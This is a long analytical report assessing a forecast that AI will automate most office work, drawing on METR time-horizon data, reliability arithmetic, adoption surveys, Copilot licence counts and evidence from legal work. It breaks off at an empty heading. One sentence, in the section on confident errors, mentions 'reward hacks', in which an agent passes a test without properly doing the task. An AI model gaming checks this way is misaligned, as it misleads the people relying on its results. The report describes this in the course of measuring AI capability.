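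The 27-hour figure is probably less reliable than the trend. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a review of its older task set, the margin of error was often a factor of two in both directions. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which dropped to about seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Much of the noise comes from the human completion times, because two competent people can take very different amounts of time to fix the same bug. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

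Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was therefore less impressive than it looks. The later gains can't be discounted for the same reason, because they came on longer tasks and have been just as fast.

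The larger difficulty for Suleyman's forecast is that METR's time-horizon tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear goals, and a program can check most of the answers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It compares the models with a new hire or freelancer who lacks background knowledge, not with an experienced employee who knows the project. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap may have narrowed since mid-2025, but it shows the risk of assuming that a 27-hour horizon in programming also applies to accounting.

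### What a 27-hour horizon means for reliability

To find the length of task at which a model succeeds more often than half the time, we need the shape of the curve. A simple version is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. At t = h the formula gives 50%, as it should. For 80% success, t/h has to be ¼, so with a horizon of 27 hours the longest task is 6.75 hours. For 99% success, t/h has to be 1/99, which gives about 16 minutes.

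The steepness of this curve is only illustrative. METR's own formula has an extra term, β, for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

The simple version sets β at 1. For Opus 4.6, METR's fitted curve gave a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and about an hour and ten minutes at 80%, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. This curve is flatter than one with a β of 1, so tasks must be much shorter for a model to complete them reliably. The table applies both values to a 27-hour horizon, assuming that newer models have a similar curve to Opus 4.6.

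| Success rate required | Longest task if β = 1 (illustrative) | Longest task if β = 0.6 (near METR's fit for Opus 4.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 46 seconds |

The bottom right-hand figure is probably absurd, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those few failures flatten the whole fitted curve. As an experiment, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks. A 27-hour horizon can safely be taken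 to mean dependable work on tasks of minutes to about an hour, though nobody knows exactly where in that range the limit lies.

The failures of OpenAI's GPT-5 were concentrated in particular tasks, which is somewhat reassuring for employers. It had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks it reliably completes could delegate them with far more confidence than a 50% success rate suggests, but the firm would have to find this out itself for its own kinds of task.

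Shorter tasks helped much less in the MIT FutureTech study than in METR's data. For a model that gives usable answers 60% of the time, making a task ten times as long lowered that rate by only 6.6 percentage points. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's original data, the same change would lower success from 60% to about 34%. They found that METR's inclusion of very short tasks mostly didn't explain the difference. They also ruled out errors in the reported task times as the main cause, since workers would have had to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5. They think the likelier reason is the work itself. An early mistake in software often ruins many later steps, whereas a weak paragraph in a report doesn't spoil the next one.

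A flat curve means that AI's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so models can complete some long tasks but also fail some short ones. In that study, the longest task that the best models could complete 80% of the time was never more than about five minutes long. A manager who splits a long report into ten small assignments therefore shouldn't expect AI to do each one reliably.

### Why the scores differ so much

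Much of the difference is due to how much context the AI is given. In GDPval and the MIT study, someone has already worked out what the client wants, collected the relevant facts and written them down, which is most of the work in many office jobs. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the material, but all of it is available, whereas in an actual firm some of it exists only in a colleague's memory.

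OpenAI has published figures on what happens when agents face assignments that people really needed done. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents completed its own researchers' assignments without human intervention:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
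| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) roughly doubled or more in seven months, but they are much lower than METR's results would suggest. With a 27-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, a model should succeed at about 79% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, even though the work was technical, which should suit them, and the OpenAI employees using them know how to instruct them better than almost anyone.

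By this measure, more than half of the assignments needed a person to step in, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Researchers may have handed over harder assignments as the agents improved, as OpenAI cautioned, and some assignments may have been impossible. A human colleague would often come back with a question too, and that wouldn't be considered a failure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates a much larger gap. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while his estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolation was therefore 133 times his OpenAI estimate and 177 times his Google estimate.

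He has a good point about messy work, but his multiples are too high. His 26.7-hour figure for 80% success comes from other people's extrapolation, which is based on a general index of benchmark scores. METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. Converting it to 80% with a β of 0.6 gives two hours and 41 minutes, about 13 times his OpenAI estimate. That is still a very large gap between a benchmark and real work. He also had hardly any data from Anthropic, whose agents may do better.

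Differences in grading explain another part of the spread. In GDPval, the AI gets credit when a professional finds two versions equally good, even if both have a flaw. Raters in the MIT study judge whether a manager would accept the work, and the judge in APEX-Agents checks every item on a list. METR's automatic checks can make AI look too good because they miss any flaw the checking program doesn't cover. When METR graded agents' work as a whole, as a colleague would, performance dropped substantially. This is consistent with the tests of a model working alone in METR's developer trial.

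These scores provide little information about how a model fails, which may matter most to an employer. In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm gives AI 100 account reconciliations that would each take a person an hour. The AI gets 90 right and ten wrong.

A model with 90% accuracy fails ten of a firm's 100 accounting tasks, each of which takes an hour by hand. If the output marks those ten, the firm's accountants do them in ten hours, and AI has fully automated the other 90. If the output doesn't show which tasks failed, somebody has to check all 100. At 15 minutes each, the checking takes 25 hours and redoing the bad ones takes another ten, for a total of 35 hours. The firm still saves 65 hours, which is a lot of money, but AI hasn't fully automated any of the tasks.

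Confident errors therefore mean that AI could satisfy reading A and still be unfit for a firm to use without supervision. This problem is also hard to capture in a test, because the designers already know the right answer or can consult experts. METR even has people check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes without properly doing the task, and correct the scores. A client who receives a tidy spreadsheet doesn't have reviewers doing this.

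### Which tasks meet the test

The case for reading A is strongest in software. On tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check, AI performs at the level of skilled professionals, and often above it, even when the work would take a person days. METR's evidence is independent, and the trend it found has held up in every reanalysis so far. Results still vary greatly with the type of task. Monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models are both everyday work for the same kind of engineer, but between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents needed no help with an estimated 79% of the monitoring assignments and only 25% of the coding ones.

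For documents a professional can produce from a complete brief, such as a memo, a summary or a simple analysis, reading A is probably met as well. GDPval's 83% is far above 50% and comes from blind comparison, which is the right method. OpenAI chose the tasks and reported the score, so an independent repeat would be useful. The MIT study partly supports this conclusion, because the average across all its models, including old ones, was already very close to 50% at average-worker quality. Legal work is the least certain case.

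In early 2026, AI agents did not yet meet the standard on longer assignments that run across many files and programs. The best agents passed about a third of the banking, consulting and legal tasks in APEX-Agents. Agents have improved quickly since then, and a pass rate above half by August 2027 seems more likely than not. That is a guess based on the trend in software, where progress has been fastest.

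AI is further behind on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two that METR included in its November tests. In one, models had to design new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither is a typical office task, and a few such tests can't settle much. But a senior lawyer's work is more like deciding which argument is worth making than like fixing a bug. Developers improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, which is hard to do for decisions whose quality only becomes clear a year later.

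None of these tests include tasks such as calming an angry client or getting two departments to agree on a deadline, which may take up most of a project manager's week. Suleyman's "most" is defensible for professional work that fits into a written brief, but his "if not all" is not. For project managers, even "most" has not yet been shown.

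## How much office work is handed to AI

AI can already do a good deal of professional work when someone gives it a complete brief. Reading B of the forecast also requires firms to hand most of that work to AI, with no person taking part. In 2026 surveys of firms or workers, the share who said they use AI ranged from 13% to almost 90%, depending on the question.

### What the surveys ask

The largest survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks, so each business answers once every 12 weeks. It asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the last two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.5% just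 before Suleyman's interview to 25.0% by 1 November.

The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and the rate that September was 10%. The think tank EIG pointed out that a firm using AI for marketing or bookkeeping could honestly answer no. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the broader wording nearly doubled the measured rate, to 18%. Most of the difference between the 10% and today's 25% therefore comes from the new wording.

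The second change came from an executive order. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", mentioning AI only as the former name. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the results. It seems to have had little effect so far. The rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% when the wording changed and rose again two weeks later.

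If adoption keeps growing as it has since February, about a third of US businesses will be using AI in August 2027. This rate is weaker evidence against reading B than it seems, because it counts a four-person plumbing firm the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and early February 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of all employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 60% to 70% of employees already worked at firms that used AI. The upper limit on the share of office work handed to AI is therefore much higher than the headline rate, and in the biggest firms it is too high to rule out reading B.

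Gallup asks workers how often they use AI in their role, sampling at random from a panel that it also recruited at random. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports the survey of 4–19 February, during which the Financial Times published its interview with Suleyman. Of 23,717 employees, 13% used AI daily, 28% at least a few times a week and 50% at least a few times a year. By August, these figures had risen to 16%, 32% and 53% (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). Technology had the highest share of daily users, at 44%, followed by finance at 29% and professional services at 24%.

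The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a third survey, a quarterly online poll of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It asks those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The last three quarterly gains were 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 points. That looks like a slowdown, but with around 3,500 workers in each round, differences of this size could easily be chance.

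Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, measures AI adoption from its customers' payments rather than a survey. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product or service that month. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), put the September figure at 55.9%, from an index covering more than 85,000 businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described this as more than half of "all businesses", which is too strong because the index covers only Ramp's customers.

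Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. A firm counts if it uses at least one technology from a list, such as software that generates text or recognizes speech.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
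| Gallup | US employees | Daily use | 16% (August 2026) |
| Gallup | US employees | Use a few times a week or more | 32% (August 2026) |
| Gallup | US employees | Use a few times a year or more | 53% (August 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18–64 | A "yes" to using generative AI for the job | 45.2% (May 2026) |
| Ramp, via Benaich | Ramp's business customers | Any payment for AI in the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
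| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more employees | Use of at least one listed AI technology | 20% (2025) |

In the Gallup rows, the share of AI users among the same people, surveyed in the same month, is 16% or 53% depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Bick and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question with no minimum frequency, so it makes sense that their 45% falls between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that a second Gallup project, with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund, found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

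Counting firms gives a lower rate of AI use than counting workers, partly because most firms are small and most people don't work in small firms. In Willison's chart of the Census data, averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in early October, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. Firm surveys can also miss some use, because one person answers for the whole business and may not know that a colleague drafts proposals in ChatGPT. In the Census supplement, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. In health care, about 9% of businesses in a recent round answered neither yes nor no.

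Workers may also be unaware of some AI tools their employer has adopted, as Beech (2026) noted in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. Some won't count an automatic writing suggestion as AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound.

Businesses that choose a young financial-software company like Ramp for their expenses are probably keener on new software than the average firm, which would push Ramp's number up. Ramp's number also leaves out free tools and AI built into other products, which pushes it down. The Census Bureau starts from a far better list of businesses, but only about 10% responded during the supplement, and the other 90% may use AI at a different rate.

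Executives report much higher use than the Census respondents. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Benaich also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function. Over a third of them worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and Beech warns that private surveys may reflect the interests of the companies that run them.

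Gallup's 32% is probably the best of these figures for reading B, because workers who use AI only a few times a year have not handed most of their work to it. Even weekly use is weak evidence, though, since asking a chatbot one question twice a week would count.

### How many hours and how many tasks

Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the executives they surveyed regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

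Bick, Blandin and Deming measure the same thing for workers in general. They ask people how many days they used generative AI and for how long each day, in broad bands such as one to four hours. They then take the midpoint of each band, as described in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. People who don't use AI count as zero. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that in May 2026 people used AI during 6.3% of all work hours, and that it saved them time equal to 2.2% of work hours.

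If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assists them for 6.3% ÷ 0.452, or about 14%, of their time. In a 40-hour week, that is about five and a half hours of AI-assisted work and two hours saved. The FRED Blog describes total assisted hours and time savings as rising steadily. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) shows that hours of AI use per user at work were flat between late 2024 and May 2026, so the growth came from more people using AI.

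The 6.3% counts only assisted hours, so it leaves out tasks that AI has fully taken over and could understate automation. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight, for example, adds nothing to it. Time savings are a better guide to full automation, since a worker who no longer has to do a task ought to report the time it used to take. The reported savings are only 2.2% of hours, which makes full automation on a large scale unlikely. Even if office workers were only half the workforce and had made all the savings, they would have saved just 4.4% of their hours.

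The estimate could be too high, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, and the programmers in METR's first trial overestimated it. It could also be too low, because a survey of people with jobs misses savings from work that an employer automated before dismissing the person who did it.

Bick and colleagues show each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to O*NET. Workers select the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use AI. Across four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, the share of workers doing a task who regularly used AI for it exceeded 50% for only 2.8% of tasks. That share was highest for reading documents for technical information (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%).

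Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". They sort tasks into bands by adoption rate, with 25.7% of tasks between zero and 10%, 31.2% between 10% and 20%, and so on. Taking the middle of each band gives a rough average of 20%, which means American workers used AI for about one in five of the important tasks they did. That covers all occupations, including nurses and truck drivers, so the average for office work must be higher. But using AI "regularly" for a task doesn't mean using it every time, and a worwho asks for an outline and writes the report alone can still report regular use.

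Only 7.9% of the workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance used AI to do it, as did only 10.7% of those who estimate the costs of projects or operations. These are ordinary desk tasks, but they are also the ones where a confident error does the most harm, so people may have good reason to keep doing them without AI.

Clerical work was the other surprise. By June Suleyman was describing his forecast in terms of administrative chores, so secretaries and clerks ought to be well ahead. Yet when Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's adoption from its exposure score, clerical jobs fell furthest short:

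| Occupation | Predicted from exposure | Actual use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, rigid procedures and a lack of reasons to experiment could all explain workers' low use of AI. Companies may also be automating work without their workers using AI. For example, a chatbot that answers customers takes over some of the representatives' work even if none of them use AI, and this survey would miss it. Low use by workers is therefore better evidence against augmentation than against automation, particularly in customer service.

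Workers will probably use AI for more tasks as they get used to it. Those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs, a difference of about 9% relative to the average number of tasks. Early users may be keener on AI, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the effect is far too small to raise AI's share from one task in five to most tasks by next August.

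In Gallup's May survey, 65% of employees at organizations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort.

### Handing over a task or getting help with it

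The surveys cited so far mostly measure whether AI is used in a task. Reading B depends on whether a person is still involved, and the Census supplement is the best independent evidence of this. Among firms that used AI, 66% said they used it only to augment tasks that people did. The other 34% used it to replace tasks, to create new ones, or both. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

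These percentages set a limit. At most 34% of AI-using firms had replaced any tasks, and 29% of those had replaced more than a small number, so at most about 10% of AI-using firms had done so. Only 18% of firms used AI at all:

0.34 × 0.29 × 0.18 ≈ 0.018

At most about 2% of US businesses had replaced more than a small number of tasks with AI in the winter when Suleyman made his forecast. Counting employees instead of firms would give a higher figure. Adoption has grown by more than a third since then, but it would still have to grow enormously for the forecast to come true. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

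AI companies have evidence that surveys can't provide, because they can see the work people do with their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of this evidence as the Anthropic Economic Index. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations, matches each one to a task on the O*NET list and labels how the person worked with the AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which draws on the index, describes automation as full delegation of the task and augmentation as collaboration.

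Anthropic's own categories are narrower. It classifies use of Claude as automation when the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or keeps returning feedback, such as an error message, until the task is done. It classifies use as augmentation when the user refines the work with Claude, asks Claude to check something the user made, or tries to learn something.

In a sample from November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of conversations on its chat service as automation and 52% as augmentation. Where businesses had connected Claude directly to their own software, automation made up about three-quarters of use in the second half of 2025. Agents have spread a lot since then, so both automation shares may well be higher now.

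The three-quarters share is best read as an upper limit on full automation in the forecast's sense, and only among the tasks people bring to Claude. Suppose a paralegal pastes in a 40-page lease, asks for a summary and closes the window. The index counts this as automation even if the paralegal then spends 20 minutes checking the summary against the lease, because the conversation contains no trace of that work. The second automation pattern is even further from the forecast, since somebody has to keep running the code and pasting in the errors.

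Matching conversations to tasks is also hard. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The main reason seems to be that the classifier has the text of a conversation but usually not the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. Most of those users were probably lawyers, managers or researchers editing a document as part of a larger task.

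This matters beyond the index because economists use such records to decide which occupations are exposed to AI. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, has done so in studying employment. Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring, uses its own model to label the records, and decides what to publish. The data still have value because they show what people actually typed, which a survey can't, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to inflate augmentation. But nobody outside the company can draw a fresh sample and check the labels, so the index isn't independent evidence.

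### Microsoft's own customers

Copilot subscriptions at Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, are a simpler measure of demand. Microsoft sells Copilot as a paid add-on to its office software, so its customers include many of the lawyers, accountants and project managers he was talking about. In January 2026, two weeks before the interview, Microsoft told investors that it had 15 million paid seats, or individual licenses, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and more than 450 million paid business seats for the office suite itself.

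15 million ÷ 450 million ≈ 3.3%

About one in 30 of Microsoft's office customers had paid for its AI assistant when Suleyman predicted that AI would take over most of their tasks within 18 months. Sales would have to grow fifteenfold to cover half of the customers Microsoft had in January.

The figure understates AI use among those customers, many of whom have free versions of Copilot or pay for ChatGPT or Claude instead. With 28% of American employees using AI several times a week that February, most were clearly using something other than a paid Copilot seat. The figure also overstates Copilot use, because a company can buy a license for someone who never opens it. It is a poor measure of all AI use, but better evidence of how few employers were yet willing to pay extra for AI inside their office software.

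### Multiplying the shares

The share of office work that AI has fully automated depends on three things, each measured in hours of work:

fully automated share = (share AI can do) × (share of that work where AI is used) × (share of that use with no person involved)

Take some illustrative numbers. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work, people use it for half of what it can do, and no person is involved in 30% of that use. Then

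0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

and AI has fully automated 12% of the work. All three shares sound fairly high for a new technology, yet the result is far from "most". Changing one at a time shows where the obstacle lies:

| AI can do | AI is used | No person involved | Fully automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
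| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

A perfect model would raise the total by only three points if people used it as they do now. Removing all human involvement would bring the total to 40%, which is still less than half. If the three shares are equal, each must exceed about 0.79, the cube root of 0.5, for the total to pass one half. If any share stays below 0.5, reading B is false whatever the other two are.

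The shares influence each other. A firm is more likely to use a reliable model and to stop checking its work, so progress in capability could raise all three shares at once. That is the best argument for expecting a sudden change, and it means the 15% in the second row is too low as a forecast. The 12% in the first row, however, is probably too high as a description of 2026. Bick and colleagues' data imply that workers across all occupations use AI for roughly one task in five. Replacing 0.5 with 0.2 brings the total below 5%, which is closer to the reported time savings of 2.2%.

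The first share has the most data, though the tests described earlier give conflicting results on tasks that span many files. Several independent surveys cover the second, though they count people and tasks more often than hours. The third is by far the least well measured. The Census supplement separates firms that replaced a small number of tasks from those that replaced more, but it doesn't group them by hours of work, and Anthropic's records don't show what happens after a conversation ends. The closest thing to a direct measurement is OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents complete its own researchers' assignments without anyone intervening, but someone may still have read the results before using them.

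## The professions Suleyman named

Suleyman named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said the change had already begun in software engineering. National averages could hide a profession where AI has gone much further than in the rest. Law has some of the most detailed evidence, because several companies test AI on legal work and law firms record the hours their lawyers bill.

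### Lawyers

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. It is one of the hardest tests of AI on legal work. An agent receives a client's file and must produce finished work, such as a report on the risks of buying a company. It passes only if the work meets every criterion on a list that experts compiled. ClawdBytes (2026), an unofficial summary of Harvey's announcement, describes one task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the file.

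Scores have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in May that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. By October the best score was about 25%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). On 19 November Vals AI, an outside testing firm, published a new run, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with a score of 27.08% on 120 tasks. Vals AI warns against comparing this run with its earlier one because Harvey had corrected the test in between. But the October score, more than three times the best score in May, came before those corrections.

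Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria. As in APEX-Agents, there is no partial credit, so missing one criterion fails the whole task. If misses were independent of each other, a model this accurate would pass about 12% of tasks with 57 criteria and 27% of tasks with 35. To pass half of the 35-criterion tasks, it would have to cut its misses from 3.7% of criteria to 2%. Misses probably cluster in the harder tasks, but the calculation shows how a small improvement in accuracy could produce a large jump in the pass rate before August 2027.

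The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes by the graders, which are two language models. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of criteria would fail 30% of flawless answers to a 35-criterion task. Harvey also had to remove 17 criteria that no answer could have met. Neither Harvey's first results nor Vals AI's table includes a score for human lawyers, who would surely miss some criteria too. The 27% is good evidence that AI needs supervision on this kind of work. It is much weaker evidence against reading A, that AI can do most professional tasks at human level, because there is no human score to compare it with.

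Ivo, which sells contract review software, ran a test that did include a human. Ivo's product, Anthropic's Claude for Word and a senior lawyer from one of the 25 largest US firms each marked up 19 real contracts. Three attorneys scored the markups, which lawyers call redlines, without knowing who had made them. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) reports that the lawyer got 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's product 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. Ivo ran the test and its product almost matched the lawyer, so this is a vendor's test, although the article repeats a description of it as independent. Surprisingly, the lawyer got less than half marks. If other lawyers score an experienced lawyer at a top firm that low, they disagree a lot about what a good redline is, and a model that scores 50% or 60% on a contract test isn't necessarily worse than a lawyer.

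Zhang and colleagues report scores in that range on three tests by their employer, micro1. The best models got 58% on contract review, 51% on long legal matters and 50% on contract negotiation, all with partial credit. No model completed any of the long matters in full.

AI has a mixed record in professional legal work. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced public defenders put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM. They found problems in 66% of the answers, even though the tool had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an assistant built for reviewing debt cases in which the debtor never responded, so the court can rule for the creditor. People who had the assistant worked faster and more accurately, whereas most earlier trials found gains in speed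 but little change in quality. The trial is evidence of augmentation, because a person made every decision.

Most lawyers now use AI. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys said they used it at least weekly, and the share who used it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. The main uses were legal research, correspondence, and writing and summarizing documents. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), based on more than 700 responses, describes AI's effect as "not an efficiency bombshell". LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten of the 1,300 legal professionals surveyed by the software company 8am used generative AI.

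These are all vendor surveys. 8am sells software to law firms, and Law360's parent company and Bloomberg both sell legal research tools with AI built in. The surveys' figures are much higher than the 40% of organizations using AI in Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey, probably because many lawyers use AI before their firm adopts it. According to LawSites, most firms still had no formal AI policy or training.

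Billable hours are a better check on reading B, that AI does most of the tasks with no human involved. If AI had taken over most of the work at law firms, lawyers would be billing far fewer hours unless clients wanted more than twice as much legal work. Zhang and colleagues, using Thomson Reuters data, report that hours at large firms grew 1.9% in 2025. Demand for litigation and employment work stayed strong through the third quarter of 2026. These hours show that lawyers are still doing the work, but not that AI couldn't do it, since firms that charge by the hour have little reason to hurry.

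Hours have fallen in patent and tax work, where AI scores relatively well, but Zhang and colleagues found that much of the decline came before generative AI was widely available. AI's scores in each field matched demand in 2022 more closely than the change in demand since then.

Employment has also held up. FindLaw (2026) reported that US legal services had 1.2452 million jobs in July 2026, 1.8% more than a year earlier, even though total US payrolls fell that month. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and count everyone on the industry's payrolls, including salaried lawyers and support staff, but they leave out most partners, who own their firms. ABA Journal's *Legal sector adds over 5K jobs in January, new federal data shows* (2026) described January's gain of 5,500 jobs as "attorney jobs", but the data don't separate attorneys from other staff. FindLaw wrote in the spring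 that many of the new jobs were for paralegals and legal secretaries. The payroll data can't confirm that either, but if it's true, it would be some evidence against the forecast, because clerical work ought to be the easiest to automate.

The February 2027 figures are best compared with those for February 2026. FRED's *All Employees, Legal Services* (2026), which is not seasonally adjusted, shows a drop of 10,600 jobs in the same January for which ABA Journal reported a gain.

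The payroll series also misses lawyers who work for banks, manufacturers and other companies outside the legal industry. In 2024 they were 29% of lawyers employed in the private sector, almost the same share as in 2019. Their number that year was 13.6% below its earlier trend, but it had already been 10.9% below in 2022, so AI can't explain most of the shortfall. However, fewer 2025 graduates found jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers, according to National Association for Law Placement figures cited by FindLaw. NY Daily Record (2026) reported that in Thomson Reuters' survey, the share of lawyers who see AI as a major threat to jobs rose from 15% to 24% in a year.

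Some people may be using AI for legal work without going to a law firm. Zhang and colleagues found that at least one party had no lawyer in 16.8% of US federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, up from 11.6% in fiscal 2022, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share had previously stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for almost two decades. In a difference-in-differences analysis, they compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts and estimated a relative rise of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise was large in civil rights cases, where a person has to write a complaint from scratch, and tiny in intellectual property cases.

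The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, though Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't rule out other gradual changes. Lawyers don't seem to have lost much business to these litigants. Household spending on legal services was 12.1% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, so perhaps many of the litigants would otherwise have given up their claims. They also still do part of the work themselves, perhaps not well, since there is evidence that courts dismiss complaints written with AI more often.

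### One contract from markup to signature

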